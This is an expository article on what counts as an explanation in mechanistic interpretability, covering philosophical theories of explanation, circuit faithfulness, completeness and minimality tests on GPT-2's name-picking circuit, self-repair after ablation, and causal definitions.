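# When does a mechanism explain a neural network's output? Formal criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability

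## What is being explained, and what counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the mechanism inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A training procedure called gradient descent sets these constants by repeatedly changing them slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error on example data. Nobody writes out the steps the trained network follows, so engineers can read every constant and compute every output without knowing how the constants produce the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a strange science. Researchers can make exact observations and repeat experiments perfectly, yet they have to study a mathematical function the way a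 naturalist studies an unfamiliar system in the wild.

Researchers have proposed many mechanistic explanations of neural network outputs. The available criteria for judging them come from causal inference, information theory, proof and the philosophy of science. All of these criteria presuppose answers to what exactly is being explained and what counts as an explanation, though these questions are easy to skip.

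### The parts of a network, and how to intervene on them

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training is over. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. The network computes them in a series of layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights and applies a simple non-linear function. A neuron is a single unit in a layer.

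Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Every layer has several attention heads, which copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. The rest of the layer works on each vector separately. At the end, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

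Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for learned features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve in an image. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Finding such a direction does not show that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, therefore set three tests for saying that some activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. Removing that information must hurt the model's performance. Finally, it must be possible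 to insert activations from another input and make the model wrongly treat the current input as having the property.

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space or a connection. The two basic interventions are ablation and patching. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many sentences, and looks at what changes. In patching, the researcher replaces it with the activation that the same component takes on another input. For example, a competent language model continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the sentence has Mary as the giver instead, the right continuation is "John". If patching a single attention head's activation from the second sentence into the first changes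 the answer from "Mary" to "John", then the head's activation affects which name the model outputs.

### Making "why?" a question that an experiment can answer

"Why did the model say Mary?" is too vague a question for these interventions to settle. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues make the same point about whether deep neural networks that predict activity in the brain's visual areas also explain it. They think the question is ill-posed without further detail, because two scientists can disagree about the answer and both be right if one means object recognition and the other means colour vision. The answer is also seldom all or nothing, since a model may provide some of the explanatory information about a phenomenon but not all of it.

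The question lacks a contrast. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's analysis, on which "why P?" is always short for "why P rather than the alternatives?" When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all. The drink example is ambiguous in the same way. The model presumably predicts "Mary" rather than "John" because something in the network registers that John's name has already come up twice, while it predicts "Mary" rather than "the" because of whatever makes it expect a name at this point. The components that matter for one contrast may have no effect on the other.

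The question also doesn't specify a set of inputs or a metric. An account of one sentence may hold only for that sentence, whereas an account of all sentences built on the same template claims a regularity. The metric matters because the same ablation can appear to have an effect under one metric and none under another. If an ablation lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by two points each and leaves all other logits unchanged, the gap between the two names stays the same, but the probability of "Mary" falls because its logit has dropped relative to those of all other words. Hu and colleagues note that patching results vary with the metric and with how the researcher corrupts the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also say what precision means.

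A testable version of the question is why, over sentences on this template, the logit of the name that occurs once exceeds that of the repeated name by the observed average amount. The behaviour to be explained is now a quantity measured over a stated set of inputs.

Answers come in several forms:

- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections which supposedly produces the behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite one that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023, a group of interacting attention heads that picks out the right name in sentences like the one above.
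- An algorithm comes with an alignment map, the rule saying which parts of the network stand for which of the algorithm's variables.
- A replacement network substitutes readable features for the model's own neurons and reproduces the model's activations as nearly as it can.
- A proof uses the explanation to derive a guarantee about the model, for instance that its accuracy is at least some figure.
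- An estimate uses the model's structure to calculate roughly how it behaves on average, without generalising from sampled outputs.

The third part of van Fraassen's analysis, after the question's topic and contrast, is a relevance relation, which determines what kind of connection an answer must have to the topic. Van Fraassen puts no limits on this relation, and Kitcher and Wesley Salmon showed that, as a result, any truth can explain any other. For any two truths A and B, we can choose a relation that holds only between A and B, and under that relation A is the correct answer to "why B?" Some restriction on relevance has to come from elsewhere, and the main philosophical theories of explanation differ over what it should be.

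### Four accounts of explanation

The modern debate starts with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* argues that to explain a phenomenon is to derive its description logically from general laws and particular facts. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, making more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Facts about the tube and the water, together with the laws of thermal expansion, entail that the column will fall and then rise. The explaining sentences must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the derivation comes after the event or before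 it.

The standard objection to the deductive ideal of explanation concerns a flagpole. One can derive the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can equally derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but that does not explain the height. Kitcher recalls a companion case, in which a magician casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the generalisation and the spell together entail that this sample will dissolve, even though the spell is irrelevant. The flagpole error is easy to make with a neural network. If a layer is invertible, one can deduce its input from its output and weights, but nobody would want to explain earlier activations by later ones. Compact proofs still follow the deductive ideal. They are guarantees about a model's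 performance that take less computation to check than running the model on every input.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objects that having grounds to expect something is different from understanding it. A falling barometer gives excellent grounds to expect a storm but doesn't explain it. The kinetic theory of gases derives the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, from the mechanics of molecules. If it did nothing else, Friedman argues, we would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same mechanics also yields Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases and the orbits of the planets. Friedman concludes that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that we have to accept as given.

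The difficulty lies in the counting, since anybody can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replies that a law really is several laws if it splits into parts that we could have grounds to accept without having grounds to accept the whole. Sentences that do not split in this way are atomic, and the size of a set of laws is the smallest number of atomic sentences equivalent to it. Let Δ be the set of consequences of a law S that are acceptable independently of S. Then, in Friedman's first definition, S explains the members of Δ if

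size(Δ ∪ {S}) < size(Δ).

Newton's laws meet Friedman's criterion because they replace many separate regularities with a few, whereas adding a conjunction of four unrelated laws leaves the number unchanged. The criterion depends on the notion of independent acceptability, and Friedman admits he has nothing very illuminating to say about it.

Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them, and the best systematisation of our beliefs derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. By this standard alone, the best pattern would be "α, therefore α", which can derive any conclusion. Kitcher therefore also requires patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must really restrict what can fill the blanks, but he gives no general rule for weighing stringency against the number of patterns and the range of conclusions. The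 flagpole example remains the main objection. Economy has no direction, so critics doubt that it can account for why the pole explains the shadow and not the reverse. Kitcher answers with the strong claim that our sense of causal direction itself comes from the patterns that unify best. Measures of description length use the same idea but count bits instead of laws or patterns. The old problem of counting remains, because the number of bits depends on the choice of language.

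Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, puts causation first. His example is the electric field around a long, evenly charged wire,

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a physical constant. The formula gives the field that the wire actually has, and also the field it would have if someone doubled the charge or measured from further off. Coulomb's law, from which the formula derives, covers what would happen if someone bent the wire into a coil. The derivation also makes plain what is irrelevant, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. An explanation, for Woodward, answers a range of such questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward (2000) adds that explanatory relationships are those that one could in principle use for manipulation and control. Fiddling with the dial of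 a barometer does not bring on a storm, and so the barometer does not explain the storm.

The "if" in these questions refers to an intervention. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention on X must be the only source of the change in X, must affect Y, if at all, only through X, and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. The usual objection is that this defines causal explanation in causal terms. Woodward concedes that the account does not reduce causation to anything simpler, but denies that it is viciously circular, because we can check that something is an intervention on X by knowing about other causal links, without already knowing whether X causes Y. The objection has little force for neural networks, where interventions come closer to this ideal than in most sciences. The researcher overwrites an activation directly, and the order of the computation ensures that any effect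 on the output runs through the overwritten number. Ablation and patching scores apply Woodward's test to single components. Causal abstraction applies it to a whole proposed algorithm, by requiring that interventions on the algorithm and on the matching parts of the network have the same effects.

Even a perfect intervention may not reveal what a part does. Hu and colleagues compare two experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. Similarly, when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines what the head did with how the rest of the network responds to its loss. For this reason, Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. They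 ask researchers to state the operation a component performs and derive from it which quantities an intervention should and should not change.

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers, also require an explanation to give the roles and organisation of a mechanism's parts. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". At a synapse, for example, one neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors, and the receiving cell depolarises. A complete description covers every step from the starting conditions to the end. If a diagram shows A → B → C and nobody can say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation is incomplete. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza) applies this scheme to explainable AI, with a neural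 network's neurons, layers and circuits as the entities. One of its examples is a circuit that Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced in the image classifier InceptionV1. Simple edge filters feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, which feed detectors of full curves. Explanatory faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation match the model's computation step by step, is a numerical form of the mechanists' requirement.

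Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that the account cannot tell good explanations from bad ones without further constraints on which parts to pick out and how finely to describe them. This problem is pressing for neural networks, where different researchers favour neurons, features, circuits or the geometry of whole populations of neurons. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice among these as a hypothesis to test against evidence from neighbouring levels. As a warning, they cite work on the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can still decode task variables after excluding the individually selective neurons.

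### Conditions for validity, and the size of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn much of this into a definition. They propose that an explanation is valid as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which maps a text to probabilities for the next token, and not the larger system of prompts, sampling methods and tools around it. They acknowledge this as a limitation, since people deal with systems, and an account of the network alone may leave much of what an agent with tools does unexplained. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is a causal story, but it fails this condition because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain from cause to effect. That excludes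 correlations (ice cream sales and shark attacks), purposes (the heart is there to pump blood) and bare appeals to law, such as "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated", even though this last example has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. An account of the rod's atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart would qualify. A falsifiable explanation is one that some result could count against, so a story that would fit any outcome of an ablation does not qualify. The ontic condition is the hardest of the four to apply, because there is no obvious test of whether a feature is real.

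A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input meets all four conditions. It concerns the model and its actual activations, it covers every step from input to output, and a single wrong multiplication would refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network f gives output y on input x. They also say that it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Judging an explanation therefore requires a measure of its size as well as a test of its validity.

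The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. Suppose that the behaviour to describe is addition "modulo 113": add two whole numbers between 0 and 112, and keep the remainder after division by 113. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries at about 6.8 bits each, which comes to roughly 87,000 bits. A line of Python does the same job:

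`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

The line above has 58 characters, or 464 bits at eight bits a character. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language, so the same behaviour has a far smaller description length as Python than as a table. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the table and stops. It is at most 464 bits, because the line above is one such program. Changing the programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to work with upper bounds. A table of random entries, by contrast, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far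 fewer short programs than tables.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility in this sense, and understanding a phenomenon with having an explanation that compresses it. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation also should not score better for being short if it is short because it gets things wrong, so the usual measure, a two-part code, counts both the length of the explanation and the bits needed to correct its errors.

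### Is there one true explanation inside the network?

The line of Python describes perfectly what a network outputs if it has learned addition modulo 113, but the network may not compute those outputs by adding and taking remainders. When Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on this task in 2023, they found that it converts the two numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations there. The Python line has behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept Nanda and colleagues' account as explanatorily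 faithful.

Explanatory faithfulness makes sense only if there is a fact about what the model's own steps are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that every network that generalises contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures, and they hold that it is unique. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for believing in the entities of physics, which is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They apply this first to the network, which predicts new data extraordinarily well, so its internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply it to an interpreter's explanation. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests under intervention, it would be a miracle if the explanation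 did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

Even if all of that is true, it does not follow that the explanation is unique. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b. One interpreter describes the layer in terms of a and b, and another uses u = a + b and v = a − b. Both descriptions predict every activation exactly, because a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2. If the next layer uses only a, that is a fair reason to call a the natural variable, but that reason depends on simplicity and use, which are not part of the argument from miracles.

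The step from success to truth also depends on how many wrong explanations would have succeeded. Suppose a search covers a thousand candidate explanations, one of which is right and certain to pass the test, while each wrong one has a 1% chance of passing. About ten wrong candidates will pass, so a candidate that passes has roughly one chance in eleven of being correct. This problem is most worrying when a computer generates the candidates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognize that an earlier formal version of Putnam's argument ignored base rates, and they refer to a later version that accounts for them. They also grant that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

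Their own remarks on precision support the same conclusion. They hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and that interpretation is always relative to a scale and a metric. One network can have many useful descriptions, but then the only plainly unique one is the full record of the arithmetic, which is not what researchers want from an explanation. The evidence that Hu and colleagues collect supports a weaker claim than uniqueness, which is that there seems to be something stable for an explanation to capture at a more abstract level than the single feature or head. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can disagree about individual features and still agree about the subspaces in which the features lie. Some circuits keep roughly the same algorithm as training continues or models grow, while the components that carry it out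 change. However, researchers have since found networks small enough to search exhaustively in which many incompatible explanations pass the same tests. A claim of explanatory faithfulness therefore has to state the level of description, the inputs and the tolerance for which it holds.

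## Testing whether the named parts are sufficient and necessary

A circuit is the simplest kind of explanation to test because it involves only the claim that certain components produce the behaviour and the rest of the network hardly matters. A researcher can test whether the circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself and checking that the behaviour stops. Either result can occur without the other, and neither result guarantees that the list of components is complete.

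### A circuit for picking the right name

The standard versions of these tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers built sentences like the one about Mary and John from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They called the task indirect-object identification because Mary is the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

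They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. At each step they looked for heads that influenced the ones they had already found. To do this they used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. The heads nearest the output, which they call name movers, attend to a name and copy it into the prediction. Other heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and these depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some heads lower the score of the right answer, perhaps because this limits the loss from confident mistakes. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

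To score a circuit, Wang and colleagues ablate all the heads outside it. They replace each head's activation with its average over sentences on the same template that mention three unrelated names. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but not the information about which name occurs twice. If M is the whole model and C is a circuit, then

F(C) = average over sentences of (logit of the right name − logit of the repeated name), with everything outside C ablated.

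The behavioural faithfulness criterion tests sufficiency. The difference between the full model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. For the 26-head circuit it was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads when they measured the 87%, so the MLPs (the parts of each layer that work on each token's vector separately) stayed intact. In a separate experiment, they ablated the MLPs in every layer after the first, and the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with working MLPs. F is also an average, so the gap can be zero even if the circuit overshoots on half of the sentences and undershoots on the other half.

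To test necessity, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers. These heads write the answer, so ablating them should have destroyed the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. A circuit that omitted the backups could still be faithful, so they added two more criteria, completeness and minimality.

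### Two toy networks

A network with two parts, A and B, is enough to show why faithfulness falls short. Suppose that both parts are active on every input of interest, that an ablated part counts as inactive, and that the output is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. Then F takes these values:

| Working parts | F when the output is A OR B | F when the output is A AND B |
|---|---|---|
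| none | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the OR network, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful because F({A}) = F(M) = 1, so A is sufficient. A is not necessary, since B alone also gives 1. A researcher who tested only whether {A} is faithful would miss B, the other half of the mechanism.

Completeness is the requirement that, for every subset K of C,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.

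The circuit and the full model should respond alike when we remove the same parts from both. Suppose the circuit is C = {A} and we remove K = {A}. This leaves nothing in the circuit, which scores 0, but leaves B in the model, which scores 1. The difference of 1 is the largest possible, and it shows that the circuit is missing the backup, B. When K is empty, the condition is the same as faithfulness, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

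The whole network is trivially complete, so there also has to be a penalty for padding. Minimality is the requirement that each part v of C makes a difference in at least one test. For every v there must be some set K of other parts in C such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The set K is essential in the OR network. Removing only A from {A, B} doesn't change the score, so that test misses A's contribution. But if we remove B first, then removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0. The same holds with A and B swapped. The circuit {A, B} is therefore complete and minimal even though neither part is necessary.

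In the AND network, removing either part takes the score from 1 to 0, so each part is necessary. Neither is sufficient alone, because the circuits {A} and {B} both fail the faithfulness test. The circuit {A, B} passes all three tests, and an empty K is enough to show minimality.

These two cases also show why the direction of patching matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names, into a run on the normal input. It tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising inserts a normal activation into a run on the corrupted input, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising one part at a time finds both A and B in the AND network but neither in the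 OR network, where the other part is still working. Denoising one part at a time finds both in the OR network and neither in the AND network.

An automated search can therefore return half a circuit with no sign that the rest is missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that denoises the parts of an AND gate one at a time. Restoring A doesn't change the output, so the search discards A as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings the behaviour back, so the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A.

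Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its normal activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. By the same reasoning, restoring the last layer's entire output would restore any behaviour. Showing that a late component is sufficient therefore reveals little about how the model arrived at the answer.

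Completeness can also miss components that affect the output, because it treats everything outside the circuit as one block. Suppose A adds 2 to the score, D adds 1 and E subtracts 1. The circuit {A} and the full model both score 2, and both score 0 with A removed. The circuit passes every completeness test, although D and E each change the output. This could happen in practice, since the name-picking network contains heads with opposing effects.

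### How the name-picking circuit did

Checking completeness on every subset is infeasible unless the circuit is small. Twenty-six heads have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a sample of sentences. Wang and colleagues chose some subsets at random, some by taking an entire class of heads, such as the name movers, and some by a greedy search that added components one at a time to maximize the discrepancy. The random sets and the classes gave small discrepancies. The greedy search found sets with discrepancies of up to 3.09, 87% of the model's original score.

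The circuit is incomplete under the definition, which covers every subset, but it is harder to say what is missing. The sets that the greedy search found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. They may point to undiscovered components, or damaging these unusual combinations of heads may make the network respond in ways that have little to do with how it normally picks a name.

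Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would favor the less complete circuit. The tests with random sets and with classes easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. The full circuit did better on minimality than on completeness. Every component changed the score by at least 1% of the original in some test, although 1% is a low bar and the choice of K was sometimes delicate.

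Wang and colleagues also tried to use the explanation to predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit. The result supports the claim that the model detects repetition more than it supports the particular list of heads.

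The definitions do not specify how small a gap must be. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still argue for standardised evaluation and list benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Networks that compensate for ablation

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same phenomenon in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

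The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the output changes when they alter the layer and hold all other components at their values from the intact run. The total effect is how much it changes when later components can respond, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the components that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large.

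This happened because later layers partly compensated for the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer with a large direct effect, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than it had before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

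For example, suppose the output is y = x + f, where x is normally u, and f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. If we set x to 0, f becomes u and y is still u. The total effect of x is therefore zero, even though x supplied the entire output on the normal run.

Compensation also occurs when a researcher removes a single head, on ordinary text as well as on chosen prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if ablating a head removes its direct contribution of 0.5 to the correct logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes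 the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Some of this self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for around 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. It happens even when the ablated head is in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can compensate for its removal. If a behaviour survives ablation, that is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part was unimportant, and also weak evidence that the circuit lacks a component.

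Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation can still detect a component when later components compensate for only part of its effect. If a head adds X to the logit and later components replace 0.7X, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3X. Ablation is therefore still useful for finding large contributors, but it ranks them poorly, because ablating two heads with the same direct effect can lower the logit by very different amounts.

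### What counts as a cause when there is a backup

Ablating one part is a version of the legal but-for test, in which an event counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down, but if fire A had never started, fire B would have done so soon afterwards. The but-for test wrongly implies that fire A did not cause the loss of the house.

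Halpern and Pearl call a cause of a particular outcome an actual cause, and they allow the but-for test to be applied under a contingency. Roughly, X is an actual cause if changing X would change the outcome in some altered situation, provided that the alteration does not interfere with the process that led from X to the outcome. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match would burn the forest down, the example has the same structure as the OR network. The first match is a cause because, under the contingency that the second arsonist drops nothing, the forest burns if and only if the first match is dropped. If the fire needs both matches, the example has the structure of the AND network, and each match passes the but-for test without any contingency. The minimality criterion for circuits works in much the same way, with the set K as the contingency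 under which a part is tested.

The hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. If we may suppose that Suzy did not throw, then whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw, and he looks like a cause too. Halpern therefore allows only contingencies that hold some variables at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we take away Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whatever else we hold at its actual value, so his throw was not a cause.

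Under this definition, neither of the two matches that could each have burned the forest is a cause by itself, because the forest still burns without one match when the other is held at its actual value. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it. The definition therefore distinguishes two components that both produce an output from one that produces it while the other is only a backup.

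The same test is easy to run on a network. The researcher ablates a name mover and overwrites the backup heads with their activations from the intact run. If the behaviour now fails, the name mover was a cause of the answer on that sentence. When the researcher freezes all the other components this way, the change in the output is the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured. They ask whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible for an output, or whether the layers that compensate after an ablation are, and suggest using actual causality to approach this question. Halpern's definition favours the layer that was active in the intact run.

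A backup that contributes nothing on the intact run is then not a cause of the answer, yet completeness requires the circuit to include it. These claims are compatible because the first concerns only why the model gave this answer on this run, while completeness also covers how the model would respond to damage. A researcher who wants to prevent a behaviour by deleting its mechanism needs to know about the backups, but someone investigating one particular output may not.

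Whether something counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. The bottle example needs separate variables for a throw and a hit, because Suzy and Billy are indistinguishable in a model that includes only the throws and the broken bottle. Similarly, a researcher who treats an entire layer as one component cannot tell which of its heads were active and which were backups. Halpern admits that there is no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

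### Counting necessity and sufficiency input by input

The average effect of ablating a part does not determine how many individual outputs depended on it. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) study this problem using three quantities Pearl had defined earlier. Suppose a behaviour occurs on 90% of inputs with the part intact and on 30% with it ablated. Let Y_on be 1 if the behaviour would occur with the part intact and 0 otherwise, and define Y_off the same way with the part ablated.

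- The probability of necessity is P(Y_off = 0 | part intact, behaviour occurs). Of the cases in which the part was working and the behaviour occurred, it is the share in which the behaviour would have failed without the part.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_on = 1 | part ablated, behaviour absent). Of the cases in which the part was missing and the behaviour did not occur, it is the share in which restoring the part would have produced the behaviour.
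- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y_on = 1 and Y_off = 0). It is the share of all cases in which the behaviour follows the part both ways.

The two percentages do not determine the last of these. Out of 100 inputs, let c be the number on which the behaviour occurs only when the part is ablated. The rest of the table then follows:

| | Occurs when ablated | Absent when ablated | Total |
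|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs when intact | 30 − c | 60 + c | 90 |
| Absent when intact | c | 10 − c | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Since no entry can be negative, c lies between 0 and 10, and the number of inputs on which the behaviour follows the part lies between 60 and 70. In general,

max(0, P(Y_on = 1) − P(Y_off = 1)) ≤ P(Y_on = 1 and Y_off = 0) ≤ min(P(Y_on = 1), P(Y_off = 0)),

which here gives a joint probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Tian and Pearl show that such bounds cannot be improved without further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which means that the part never prevents the behaviour. Then c is 0 and the joint probability is exactly 0.6. For neural networks this is a risky assumption, given the heads that push against the right answer and the ablations that improve a prediction.

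In medicine, researchers can often do no better than these bounds, because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. With a deterministic network, a researcher can run every input twice, once with the part intact and once with it ablated, and count c. If c is 4, the joint probability is 0.64, the probability of necessity is 64/90, or about 0.71, and the probability of sufficiency is 64/70, or about 0.91. The replacement activation must be fixed for each input, because if the researcher draws it at random from other inputs, the answer for a given input may depend on the draw.

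Pairing the runs gives more information than comparing separate samples. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, adapt the joint probability to explain a trained model by regions of its input space. They sample inputs inside a region and, independently, inputs outside it. Then they multiply the share of the inside sample that gives the target output by the share of the outside sample that does not. With the figures above, the product would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, whatever the value of c. Independent sampling is reasonable for regions, since an input inside a region has no natural counterpart outside it. But ablation runs can be paired by using the same input in both, and multiplying their averages would lose the information this pairing provides.

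Pearl's sufficiency is also weaker than the sufficiency of a circuit. In the AND network, restoring A produces the behaviour whenever B is working, so A has a joint probability of 1. But the circuit {A} fails the faithfulness test, because the test ablates B. In the OR network, the circuit {A} passes, but A has a joint probability of 0 because the behaviour occurs with or without it. Researchers therefore need to specify whether the rest of the network is running normally or ablated when they call a part sufficient.

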